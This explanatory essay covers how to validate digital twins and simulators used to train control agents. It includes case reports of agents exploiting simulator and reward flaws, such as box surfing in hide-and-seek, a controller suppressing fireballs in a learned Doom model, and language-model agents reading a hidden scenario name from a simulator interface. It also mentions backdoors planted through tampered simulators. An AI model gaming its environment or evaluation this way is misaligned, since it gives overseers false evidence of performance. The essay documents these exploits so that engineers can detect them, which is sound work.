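Even without those assumptions, records can rule out some twins. The idea comes from the econometrician Charles Manski, who showed in 1990 how to bound an average when some of the data is missing for unknown reasons. His method keeps the observed outcomes and fills in the missing ones first with the worst possible values, then with the best.

Half the drivers in the fleet braked hard, and their cars stopped in 30 m on average. Suppose that every car of this make needs between 20 m and 80 m to stop. If the other half of the cars would all have stopped in 20 m under hard braking, the fleet's average would be 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25 m. If they would all have needed 80 m, it would be 55 m. The true average under hard braking must lie between 25 m and 55 m, so a twin that predicts 22 m or 60 m is wrong, whatever the drivers knew.

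In general, if a share p of the operators took the action, with an average result m, and results can only lie between y_lo and y_up, then the average Q that would follow if everyone took the action satisfies

p·m + (1 − p)·y_lo ≤ Q ≤ p·m + (1 − p)·y_up

This interval covers a fraction 1 − p of the possible range, which is a serious weakness for long sequences of actions. If doctors follow a given treatment plan with 50% probability at each of four steps, only 6% of patients receive the full plan, and the interval covers 94% of the range.

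Cornish and colleagues narrow the interval by looking at subgroups, for example patients whose blood pressure stays low for the first two hours. Within a well-chosen subgroup, most patients may have received the same treatment, which makes p large. But nobody knows whether a patient who left the plan after one hour would have stayed in the subgroup under the full plan, so Manski's bounds work only for subgroups defined by patients' condition at the start. Cornish and colleagues instead check each patient's membership only up to the point where the treatment departs from the plan. They prove that the resulting bounds are still valid and can't be tightened without adding assumptions.

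### The test on a simulated patient

A tester picks an outcome, a plan of action and a subgroup, then runs the twin under that plan from the starting conditions of real cases. If the twin's average outcome falls outside the bounds by more than chance can explain, the twin is wrong about that plan in that subgroup.

Cornish and colleagues applied this to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. The real data came from 11,677 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in the intensive care units of a Boston hospital. The team followed each patient hourly for four hours. The actions were doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure, grouped into 25 combinations.

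The team used data from 583 patients to decide what to test and kept data from the other 11,094 for the tests, so that they could not pick hypotheses that happened to fail in the test data. They examined 14 quantities, including heart rate, skin temperature and the concentration of various salts in the blood. They tested 1,442 hypotheses against 26,115 simulated runs, and corrected for the number of tests so that the chance of even one false rejection was at most 5%.

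Pulse failed at least one test on 10 of the 14 quantities. The team rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses for chloride in the blood, 21 of 94 for sodium, 13 of 94 for potassium and 10 of 86 for skin temperature. Pulse consistently put chloride and skin temperature too low and sodium and glucose too high, which gives its developers a starting point for fixing it. With Manski's original bounds, the team could reject only 1 of 46 hypotheses about chloride and none about potassium, so it found most of these faults only because of the subgroups.

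The team capped each quantity at its 20th and 80th percentiles because a narrower range of possible outcomes gives tighter bounds. The tests therefore compare averages of capped values, so a twin that was wrong only about extreme readings could pass, even though those readings may be what a doctor most needs to know about a patient with sepsis.

The team also compared Pulse with the records directly, as in an ordinary held-out test. For bicarbonate, another substance in the blood, the simulated and recorded averages were close together in one subgroup and further apart in another, yet the causal test rejected Pulse only in the first. This can happen because hidden differences between patients can explain very little when nearly all of them received the treatment in question, so a small discrepancy is enough to reject the twin. Hidden differences might explain even a large discrepancy when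 few patients received the treatment.

### How much a pass is worth

A bad twin can easily pass this test. The faulty twin of the car, for example, predicts 30 m, which is within the bounds of 25 m and 55 m. The rarer an action is in the records, the wider the bounds become, and if nobody in the records took the action, the test never rejects the twin. An agent that improves on the current operators presumably does so by acting differently from them, so the test is least able to check the decisions that most need checking.

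Cornish and colleagues accept that passing many tests does not show that a twin is correct, but they would rather draw no conclusion than a misleading one. The correct twin of the car, with its average of 45 m, also passes their test, whereas directly comparing the twins with the records would make the faulty one look better. Each failure they find also identifies a situation in which users should distrust the twin. Engineers can add an assumption afterwards to get tighter bounds if they have good reason to believe that the records omit nothing important or that hidden factors had only a limited influence. Cornish and colleagues see the method as one part of a larger assessment that would include expert review and code inspection.

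This is a good reason to run the test, but passing it does not justify deploying anything. To justify deployment, a team needs data that include the new actions. Engineers can often collect such data more easily than doctors can, since varying a pump's speed at random within safe limits raises fewer ethical problems than varying a drug. The test also assumes that the real system will behave after deployment as it did in the records, an assumption that fails once a twin drifts out of date.

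A failed test also doesn't always mean a bad decision. Pulse got the skin temperature wrong, but a doctor choosing a dose of fluid might choose the same dose if it were right. Finding out whether an error changes the decision requires a measure of accuracy that takes the decision into account.

### Measuring a twin by the decision it supports

Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in Agentic AI-based Wireless Network Optimization*, propose such a measure for twins of mobile networks. A network twin usually combines several models, such as models of how radio signals travel, how users move and how much data they send, and engineers check each one separately. Tao and colleagues argue that these separate scores do not show how good the twin is as a whole. A twin with an excellent signal model and a poor movement model may train a worse agent than a twin in which both models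 are mediocre.

Their measure, the DT-bisimulation metric, compares only what the agent deals with: states, actions and rewards. The distance between a real state s and a state s′ in the twin is

d(s, s′) = max over a of { |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + γ·W(P, P′; d) }

R and R′ are the rewards for action a on the real system and in the twin, and P and P′ are the probabilities of the next states. W is the Wasserstein distance between P and P′. Turning P into P′ means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of each amount moved times the distance it moves. The distance between states is d itself, so confusing two states adds little to W if they lead to similar rewards and a lot if they do not. As in the simulation lemma, a reward error that recurs at every step counts 1/(1 − γ) times as much as one that occurs only at the first step.

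Tao and colleagues had earlier proved a bound that uses this measure:

loss after deployment ≤ α × mismatch + β × loss in training

The loss after deployment is how far the trained policy falls short of the best possible one on the real network, and the loss in training is the corresponding shortfall inside the twin. α and β are constants. The bound has the same form as those in the previous section, but it leaves out errors that don't affect rewards.

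The researchers tested the measure on a small real network with one base station and three devices: a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone streaming live video. The agent had to divide the radio capacity among the devices. The researchers built 120 twins from 36 hours of recordings, all neural networks that differed in size and training time. They calculated each twin's mismatch, trained an agent in that twin, and ran the resulting policy on the real network.

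None of the twins with a low mismatch produced a bad policy. Some with a high mismatch produced good ones, which Tao and colleagues attribute to coincidence. Training agents only in the six twins with the lowest mismatch, out of 120, gave a policy comparable to the best from all 120. This cut the amount of training by 95% and the performance lost while testing inferior policies by more than 97%. Choosing twins at random worked less well, and so did choosing those in which the agent scored highest. The selection effect would lead us to expect the latter result.

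This evidence is unusually direct because the team ran every policy on the real network, including those it expected to fail. But the network was tiny, and the mismatch is an estimate from recordings. Tao and colleagues argue that data gathered under the network's default settings is enough, since the network follows the same rules whichever policy controls it. That is true if the recorded state includes everything relevant and the default settings cover every action. The fleet of cars fails the first condition and the cooling plant fails the second, so in either case the measured mismatch could be small even though the twin is faulty.

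The ASIMOV project looked for a rule that converts the accuracy wanted from an agent into the accuracy required of the twin, and concluded that there is none. For an agent that must focus a microscope to within a given tolerance, such a rule would give the accuracy needed in the twin's images. Modrakowski (2024), in *How do you validate the Digital Twin in Digital Twin-based Reinforcement learning?*, states that this cannot be inferred directly from the agent's required accuracy. The agent's accuracy also depends on the learning algorithm, and nobody can say in enough detail what information the agent uses from the images. An agent might ignore most of an image and depend heavily on one faint ring in it.

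Wild and colleagues therefore replaced accuracy with usefulness as the goal for a twin that trains agents. The most direct check is to train an agent in the twin, run it on the real system and have an expert judge the outcome. They regard a bad outcome as inconclusive, because the fault may lie in the agent, and a good outcome as proof that the twin is valid. This second claim is too strong, because poor twins sometimes produced good policies in the wireless experiment. A good outcome supports the policy that was tested, but not necessarily the next one trained in the same twin.

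They also considered comparing the agent's individual actions with those an expert would take, but this could penalise an agent for finding a better action. Their example is move 37 by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first took the move for a mistake.

Modrakowski's own test falls between comparing raw outputs and comparing final results. A real camera films a monitor that shows a simulated road, and a lane-keeping program uses the camera's picture to steer. The twin imitates the monitor and the camera, including blur and brightness, and feeds its picture to the same program. The test measures how far apart the two vehicles are at set points along the road, so an error in brightness counts only if it changes where the vehicle goes.

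A twin used as a safety check needs yet another kind of accuracy. Wild and colleagues suggest that such a twin of the microscope could be acceptable even if it produced poor images, as long as it erred on the side of caution about the currents in the magnetic lenses. They found it hard to propose a way to measure this kind of accuracy, because the necessary data would come from near-crashes and damaged equipment.

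### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Several standards demand more evidence where an error would do more harm. A simulator that wrongly clears a driving system for the road may cause deaths, while a twin that misjudges when to clean a chiller wastes some electricity. Cornish and colleagues describe the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' V&V 40 standard (2018) as a risk-based framework for assessing a model's credibility on many factors, including the quality of its source code and its mathematical form. They add that such guidelines are still far from a procedure that someone could run on an actual twin.

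DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations, has a recommended practice for digital twins. According to DNV's *Taking digital twins from hype to real value*, both the working procedures and the technical requirements depend on how critical the application is. DNV's (2023) edition covers a twin from concept to operation, and the maturity of the organisations that build and maintain it. Its stated aim is trustworthy output from the twin. That concerns the opening section's first claim, that the twin predicts well, so a policy trained in the twin would need its own evidence.

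Rules for automated driving cover the controller as well as the model. In June, UN News (2026) reported the adoption of global rules that require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety agency, says the draft rules also required a system for managing safety, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once it is on the road. Japan's representative explained, in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, that the draft relied on these more than on fixed tests with a pass mark. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make the last step of the ordinary held-out test a legal duty by requiring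 manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations.

The rules are not yet binding everywhere. Countries that signed the agreement on global regulations still have to bring the rules into national law. A parallel regulation, No. 185, counts as adopted unless enough countries object within six months. The United Nations (2026) received the draft on 28 July 2026, so that period cannot end before late January 2027.

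These rules apply to the finished driving system, whether its policy was trained in simulation or written by engineers. But the credibility criteria that UN News describes are for environments used in testing, and a policy trained in the same simulator may pass the virtual tests by exploiting the simulator's errors. Manufacturers must also carry out track and road tests, which offer some protection. A presentation from late 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the documents relating to the new rules, proposes a separate management system for AI that would cover how companies develop and validate their models. This system would rely on organisational procedures and set no technical requirements, so each company would presumably decide how accurate a training simulator has to be.

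## Case reports: agents that exploited flaws in simulated physics

Researchers have published accounts of agents they caught exploiting a simulator's errors. Most concern games and simple simulated creatures, not digital twins, but they describe how the exploitation worked in detail that theory and recorded data cannot supply.

### Simulator flaws and reward flaws

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures built from blocks, using an evolutionary algorithm, which scores a population of designs, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts, describes two ways this went wrong. On land, Sims scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds, hoping it would learn to walk, but the algorithm produced tall, rigid creatures that moved by falling over.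 In water, some creatures twitched small parts of their bodies very fast and shot forward at impossible speeds, because errors in the simulator's arithmetic gave them free energy.

The falling towers exploited a flaw in the reward. A real tower also moves fast as it falls, so the physics was right, but the score did not measure what Sims wanted. Giving each creature time to fall before scoring began solved the problem. The twitching swimmers exploited a flaw in the simulator. Sims did want fast swimming, but the creatures achieved it in a way that would not work in real water. An engineer can tell the two flaws apart by asking whether the behaviour would earn the same score on the real system. A falling tower would, so a more accurate simulator would have stopped only the twitching.

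Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 more recent cases in *AI Finds A Way*. They separate reward flaws from environment flaws largely by whether the remedy is to revise the reward or repair the environment, though they accept that the distinction is fuzzy. In one case, agents commanding small armies in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game's built-in AI, a competent player, then took over and fought for them. The researchers saw the scores rising and thought training was going well until they looked at the behaviour. They changed the rules at the edge of the area. Dharna and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as a reward flaw if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

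Other failures happen when the physics and the goal are right but a practical limit is missing. A learned controller for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for a different purpose. This worked on the real machine, but it caused so much mechanical strain that the physicists asked the team never to do it again. Every engineer there took this limit for granted, but nobody had written it down. The team retrained the controller without those coils. *AutoEnergyDesign* (2026) describes a milder example, in which a language-model agent designs energy systems in a simulator. Higher efficiency adds no cost in the cost model, so the best design always has the highest efficiency allowed.

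### The humanoid that glided on its hips

A standard test for learning algorithms is to make a simulated humanoid walk. The run normally ends if the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time on robots that have fallen over. Batra and colleagues, whose account appears in Dharna and colleagues' collection, removed this limit to see what would happen. Their algorithm collected as many different gaits as it could, sorted by the share of time each foot touched the ground. They assumed no gait could keep both feet off the ground the whole time. But the humanoid fell over and propelled itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly ever touching the ground.

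Dharna and colleagues classify this as exploitation of the environment and later attribute it to bugs in the physics engine, but they don't identify a bug. The reward has no obvious flaw either, because the algorithm was searching for a gait at every level of foot contact and found one. The height limit was a rule for stopping a run, not part of the simulated physics.

On this evidence, the glide is an unexpected solution to the task that the researchers set, not either kind of flaw. If a trial on a real robot showed that the glide needed a floor more slippery than any real one, it would instead be a simulator flaw. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a simulated six-legged robot met the same zero-contact condition by flipping onto its back and walking on its elbows. They list it among the valid solutions.

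### Actuation and contact

The best-known case of simulator exploitation comes from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, mostly from the AI company OpenAI, trained hiders and seekers against each other in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers earned the opposite. The agents could move, grab boxes and ramps, and lock them in place.

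After about 25 million rounds the hiders were building shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million rounds the seekers were dragging a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had thought that locking the ramps would be the last new strategy.

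Someone standing on a real box cannot pull it along, because their feet push it backwards as hard as their arms pull it forwards. The game's movement action applied a force to the agent even when it was not touching the ground, and applied no opposite force to anything else. Grabbing the box tied it to the agent, so the two moved together. The flaw is in actuation, the way a simulator turns a command into a force.

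The researchers left the rule alone, and the hiders learned to lock every box before the seekers could move. Leaving it was reasonable in a study of competition, and Baker and colleagues count the surfing as one of six stages of strategy. A team training a real robot would have had to correct the force. The researchers also tracked how far boxes moved, but surfing raised that figure only slightly, so they might not have noticed it from the statistic alone.

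The hiders also found a flaw in the contact physics. By pushing a ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, they could force it through the wall, where no seeker could use it. Dharna and colleagues mention no fix for this flaw. Sims's creatures exploited a similar one. When they knocked the corners of two body parts together in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw them into the air. During the development of NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolved robots wiggled up vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine, which the developers had to work around. The section on paired trials describes robots that slid along simulated walls.

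### Missing boundaries

An early version of the hide-and-seek world had no edges. Hiders picked up a piece of wall and ran backwards indefinitely, staying hidden behind it, so the seekers could never win. The team added outer walls and a penalty of 10 points for any agent that strayed too far. The case is borderline because running away breaks no law of physics, but the strategy relied on endless space, which no real playground has.

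The same kind of omission occurred in an engineering problem. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), a language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs that arrange solar panels above a flat roof in Boston. A simulator traced sunlight onto each arrangement at six-minute intervals through one midsummer day and scored it by the energy collected. The search soon found designs about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but some of their panels floated in mid-air, where light could pass underneath them.

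The simulator modelled only light, so it did not require panels to have any support. Google's coding agent Antigravity, which checked the results with a human expert, spotted the floating panels and proposed a fix. A short program starts from the panels that touch the ground and moves from each to any panel that shares a corner with it. If the program cannot reach every panel, the design gets a heavy penalty.

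Agents can also exploit missing boundaries in a simulator's software. *CausalGame* (2026), which presents a test of causal reasoning, reports that some language-model agents were suspiciously well informed because they had read the name of the hidden scenario from the simulator's interface instead of doing experiments.

### Time steps and arithmetic

After floating panels were excluded, Brenner and colleagues' search found more high-scoring designs. These contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. At that scale, the simulator's limited numerical precision made it miss collisions between light and panels. Light passed through solid material that should have cast a shadow, and several panels could collect the same ray.

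After further patches, the best design collected about 2.3 times as much energy as a flat panel and 2.9% more than an open cube, a human design with the same panel area. These gains are much smaller than the floating panels seemed to offer. They also come from the same simulator, and one more undetected flaw could account for an advantage as small as 2.9%.

Sims's swimmers exploited numerical integration, the method by which a simulator moves from one moment to the next. The simplest version, Euler's method, treats every velocity and force as constant during each step. For a weight on a frictionless spring, each step of length h multiplies the energy by

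1 + ω²h²

where ω measures how fast the weight oscillates, in radians per second. The true factor is 1, because energy is conserved. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow oscillation (ω = 1) gains 0.01% per step, which is easy to overlook. A fast one (ω = 50, or about eight oscillations a second) gains 25% per step. The simulator therefore worked well for ordinary movements, and evolution favoured the twitching for which it didn't.

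Cheney and colleagues, who evolved soft robots, tried to save computing time by giving robots with fewer cells a longer time step. Evolution then produced robots of only a few cells. In one long step, the bottom of such a robot could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed the robot out again, and the repeated pushes made it vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how they calculated the time step.

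In 1997 Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once. The fault turned out to be in the simulator, not the algorithm. Some solutions braked so hard that the force exceeded the largest number the computer could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator treated zero force as no strain on the pilot or the aircraft, so these solutions received a perfect score.

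### Blind spots in a learned simulator

A simulator that is learned from data, rather than written as equations, can be badly wrong about situations its training data did not cover. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained one on 10,000 rollouts of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the learned simulator, scored by survival time.

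In early experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the controller moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing during some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it disappear. This is impossible in the real game. They explain that the controller reached situations unlike those in the random rollouts, where the simulator's predictions were unreliable. The controller also received the simulator's internal memory as an input, which they say made it easier to find movements that would manipulate that memory.

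Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by adding randomness. The simulator predicts a range of possible next moments and picks one at random. A setting called the temperature controls how much these picks vary. A trick that depends on a precise error is harder to repeat when the simulator's response varies. They trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in the actual game 100 times. The table shows average survival in time steps, out of a maximum of 2,100.

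| Temperature | In the learned simulator | In the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the actual game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so it could score almost perfectly without learning to dodge. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the game, and the controller did better in the game than in training. At 1.30, the two scores almost agree, but the policy is worse than at 1.15, which is another example of a small performance gap that does not indicate a good policy.

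Randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit without correcting them, and too much of it made the task too hard to learn. Scores in the learned simulator fell steadily as the temperature rose, so they could not be used to find the best temperature. Finding it took 500 runs of the actual game, which few owners of a real plant would allow. Policies for the walking robot ANYmal also exploited a learned simulator, but they belong with the controlled experiments.

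### How the cases came to light

People noticed most of these exploits because the behaviour looked absurd or the score was too good. A policy that gained 3% from slightly wrong friction would probably have gone unnoticed, so published cases are likely to overrepresent spectacular exploits. A simulator flaw can also mislead an agent that isn't exploiting it, without producing a result that looks absurd. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tested language-model agents on estimating thermal properties with imperfect simulators and found that they confidently reported wrong values.

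The collections also cannot show how common exploitation is. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues also chose cases because they were surprising. Nobody counted the training runs without exploits or could count the exploits that went unnoticed. OpenAI's article about the hide-and-seek project gives an informed opinion, that agents exploit the environment or the physics engine "quite often", but no rate.

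Any rate of exploits would also depend heavily on the set-up. Training in the full hide-and-seek world went through all six stages, including box surfing, but in variants with one hider and no walls it stopped after two, with the hider running away behind boxes.

In these cases, evolution, reinforcement learning and search by a language model all exploited flaws in simulated physics, so the problem is not limited to one kind of algorithm. Fixing one flaw may not be enough. A team searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected their model, the next search produced a solution that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. None of the policies that exploited false physics in these cases later controlled a real machine, so the cases provide no evidence about the damage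 such a policy might do.

### Sound strategies that looked like bugs

A surprising result can be correct, though an engineer who has read enough of these stories may start to see every one as a bug. Dharna and colleagues' collection includes an account by the physicist Mario Krenn, who in March 2014 set a program to design quantum optics experiments in a simulator, using equipment from a real laboratory. The program had two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of entangled (linked) photons in three possible ways. Krenn thought the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with 10.

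The design was sound, although it first looked like the cases above, in which a simulator gave an impossible result. Krenn worked this out over several days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor. He had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, all four photons came from one crystal or all four came from the other, with both possibilities in quantum superposition. Which crystal they came from was an extra property that could be entangled. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about and nobody had connected with entanglement.

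Krenn traced the result back to known physics instead of changing the simulator to rule out a tenth dimension. That change would have made the simulator less accurate, and the discovery would have been lost. The work that followed led to new predictions, and several groups have since observed some of them in the laboratory.

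## Tests inside the twin: detecting exploitation and verifying the policy

A policy that gains only a few per cent from a flaw in a twin can look ordinary, unlike the spectacular exploits in the case reports, so engineers have to look for the flaw. Several tests can find it without touching the real system. Most compare the candidate policy with the incumbent under the same altered conditions to see whether the candidate's advantage remains.

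### Checking the physics along a rollout

A simulated run that breaks a law of physics contains an error, whatever the real system would have done. For a machine with motors and friction, an engineer can check the energy at each step by calculating

r = ΔE − W + Q

where ΔE is the change in the energy stored in the machine, W is the work that the motors put in, and Q is the energy lost to friction. The result should be zero. If the values of r over a rollout add up to a positive total, the simulator has supplied energy from nowhere. If that total is much larger for the candidate than for the incumbent, the candidate may be exploiting the error.

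Engineers can check momentum and mass in the same way. A system's total momentum changes only when an outside force acts on it, and all the water that flows into a pipe junction must flow out again. Engineers can also compare every command with what the real motor or valve can do, including how fast it can move.

Different flaws break different physical laws. Sims's twitching swimmers and the overlapping solar panels that collected the same ray of light would fail the energy check. The hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes would fail the momentum check, because no outside force pushed them. The floating solar panels would pass every check, since a panel in mid-air breaks no law of optics.

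Numerical error in the simulator limits how small a fault these checks can detect. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) measured this limit on Acrobot, a standard simulated two-link pendulum with a motor at the joint between the links. The pendulum's energy should stay constant when the motor is off. At the default time step of 0.2 seconds, the energy drifted by about 0.36%, which was enough to hide a 30% error in the mass of a link. At 0.05 seconds, the drift fell to about 0.0004%, and the check could detect a 0.1% error in mass.

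They also planted 15 faults in simulations of Acrobot and a small robot arm, such as a wrong mass, a missing term in the equations and sensor readings in the wrong order. Their checks found all 15 and identified which physical constraint each one broke. With slight noise in the readings, the checks found 12. The method needs a trusted specification to compare the simulator with, so it verifies the code but does not validate the equations. It also does not yet cover walking robots, whose repeated contact with the ground is a common source of exploits.

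Such checks are needed even when training goes smoothly. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave an Acrobot agent a bonus based on a formula for the pendulum's energy. When they took the formula from a simulator in which the mass was wrong by 100%, the agent learned about as fast as with the correct formula.

### Rerunning with a smaller time step

To find errors that come from the simulator's time step, an engineer can proceed as follows:

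1. Keep the policy fixed, along with the interval between its decisions.
2. Halve the simulator's internal time step, and rerun the candidate and the incumbent from the same starting states with the same weather.
3. Halve the step again.
4. Repeat the runs with a different solver, such as one that calculates the forces several times within each step.

In a constructed example, a hotel's heat pump must put 100 kWh of heat into a water tank every night, which raises the water from 38 °C to 46 °C. At 38 °C, the pump needs 0.23 kWh of electricity for each kWh of heat. Each further degree adds 0.01 kWh to that figure, and running at full power adds another 0.02 kWh. The incumbent policy heats the tank gently over eight hours. The candidate policy, trained in a twin, does all the heating in half an hour at full power. The twin uses half-hour steps and calculates the pump's efficiency from the water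 temperature at the start of each step.

| Simulator's time step | Incumbent's electricity | Candidate's electricity | Candidate compared with incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 26.8 kWh | 25.0 kWh | 7% less |
| 15 minutes | 26.9 kWh | 27.0 kWh | Under 1% more |
| 7.5 minutes | 26.9 kWh | 28.0 kWh | 4% more |
| Exact solution | 27.0 kWh | 29.0 kWh | 7% more |

With a half-hour step, the twin calculates the whole burst as if the water stayed at 38 °C, although it ends at 46 °C. The candidate therefore appears to need 100 × (0.23 + 0.02) = 25 kWh. With 15-minute steps, the twin calculates the second half of the burst at 42 °C, and the saving disappears. The incumbent's figure hardly changes, because the water warms by only half a degree in each of its half-hour steps.

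The candidate would use 7% more electricity than the other controller, although the second row makes them look equally good. In a simple method like this one, the error is roughly proportional to the step, so halving the step removes about half the error. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first therefore estimates the result for an infinitely small step: 2 × 27 − 25 = 29 kWh. The next pair of runs also gives 2 × 28 − 27 = 29 kWh, which confirms that the rule applies here. More accurate solvers leave a much smaller share of the error after halving, so the correction is smaller too.

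An energy check would not have found this flaw, because in every row the electricity and the heat drawn from the outside air add up to the 100 kWh of heat that enters the tank.

Shrinking the time step brings the simulator closer to the exact solution of its own equations, but those equations may still leave out a slow valve or a leak. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow rapidly, engineers also have to compare average returns over many rollouts, because single runs diverge for harmless reasons. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael compared pairs of software releases that simulated a double pendulum on a cart with the same physics. After one step, the results differed only by rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, but those differences grew tenfold every 32 steps.

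### Varying the uncertain parameters

Engineers rarely know a twin's parameters exactly. They can draw many sets of values from the measured ranges, run both controllers with each set, and count how often the candidate does better. If friction could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 and the candidate does better only at exactly 0.50, it isn't ready for use.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) argue in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* that if an agent's high reward disappears when the physics changes slightly, the agent was exploiting a bug. But the reward may also disappear because the agent tuned its behaviour too finely to correct physics.

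An exploit can also survive the variation. Suppose the hotel's engineers know only that each extra degree of water temperature raises energy use by between 0.008 and 0.012 kWh per kWh of heat. In the twin with half-hour steps, the candidate appears to save energy across this range, from 4% at the lower end to 9% at the upper end, but an exact calculation shows that it uses 2 kWh more than the incumbent at every value. Engineers should therefore refine the time step before they vary the parameters.

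The ranges also need to be chosen carefully when the records leave several combinations of parameters equally plausible. In the cooling plant example from the recorded-data section, any twin whose two coefficients add up to 15 fits the records perfectly. Turning the pump down from step 4 to step 2 could save between 0 and 30 kW, depending on how the 15 is split between the coefficients for demand and pump speed. An engineer who varied the coefficients only near one fitted pair would see a far narrower range of savings than the records justify.

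### Replaying the policy in another simulator

An independently built second simulator is unlikely to have the same bugs as the first. The engineer first gives both simulators the same starting state and sequence of actions, and compares the results after one step. A large difference often has a mundane cause, such as a reversed sign or different units. Once the simulators agree on these conventions, the engineer runs the candidate and incumbent policies in both and checks whether the candidate's advantage is similar in each.

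If both controllers score lower in the second simulator, the task may be harder there. If only the candidate's advantage disappears, that advantage depended on something the two simulators handle differently. The replay does not show which simulator is right, but engineers can look for the moment when the runs diverge and investigate that situation.

The simulators need to be independent enough that they don't share the same errors. Two twins that use the same physics engine share its collision code, and two fitted to data from the same faulty sensor share its error. Two teams could also model the Madrid house separately and both leave out the steam from the shower. Where a simulator comes from also matters for security. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tampered simulator can plant hidden behaviour in a policy.

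### Looking for places where the model is guessing

For a learned simulator, engineers can train an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same recordings but with different random starting settings or different samples of the data. They run the policy in one model and, at every step, use all of the models to predict the next state. The predictions should nearly agree where recordings are plentiful, but they spread out where recordings are scarce because each model fills the gaps differently. A policy that earns most of its advantage where the spread is unusually wide is suspect.

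A simpler measure is the distance from each simulated state and action to the nearest ones in the calibration data, after scaling each sensor by how much it normally varies. The distance has to include the action. The cooling plant's records, for example, contain a demand of 4 and a pump step of 2, but never the two together. As a rough guide to which distances matter, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports that, in simulation, policies that made a robot fall strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than a working policy did.

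Neither measure detects an error that comes from the data. In the fleet of cars with unrecorded brake pads, every hard stop on record took 30 m. All the models in an ensemble would predict 30 m for every car, so there would be no disagreement, even though many of those predictions would be wrong by 30 m. Distance can also flag accurate predictions as unreliable, because a twin built from sound equations may be accurate far from any recording.

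Engineers can also use the uncertainty during training, by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

Here u is the ensemble's disagreement about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily that disagreement is penalized. The penalty steers the policy away from states and actions where the models' predictions are uncertain.

In theory, a large enough penalty makes the policy's score in the twin a safe underestimate. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the twin calculates them correctly. By the reasoning behind the simulation lemma, if the twin misplaces a share p of the probability at one step, the return changes by at most γp/(1 − γ). If the penalty is at least that large at every step, the penalised return in the twin cannot exceed the real return. But with γ = 0.99 and 1% of the probability misplaced, the penalty would have to be 0.99 per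 step, nearly as large as the maximum reward. In practice, engineers choose a smaller λ by trial and give up the guarantee. They also base the penalty on disagreement, which is only an estimate of the error.

A heavy penalty would also steer the policy away from the one change worth making. Turning down the cooling plant's pump would save electricity, but the penalty would discourage it because no operator ever tried it.

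### Training over many versions of the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator instead of the reward. At the start of each rollout, the program draws new values for parameters such as friction, mass and sensor noise, and the agent learns a single policy that does well on average across all these versions. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael observe that the field usually manages the sim-to-real gap this way rather than by locating the discrepancy.

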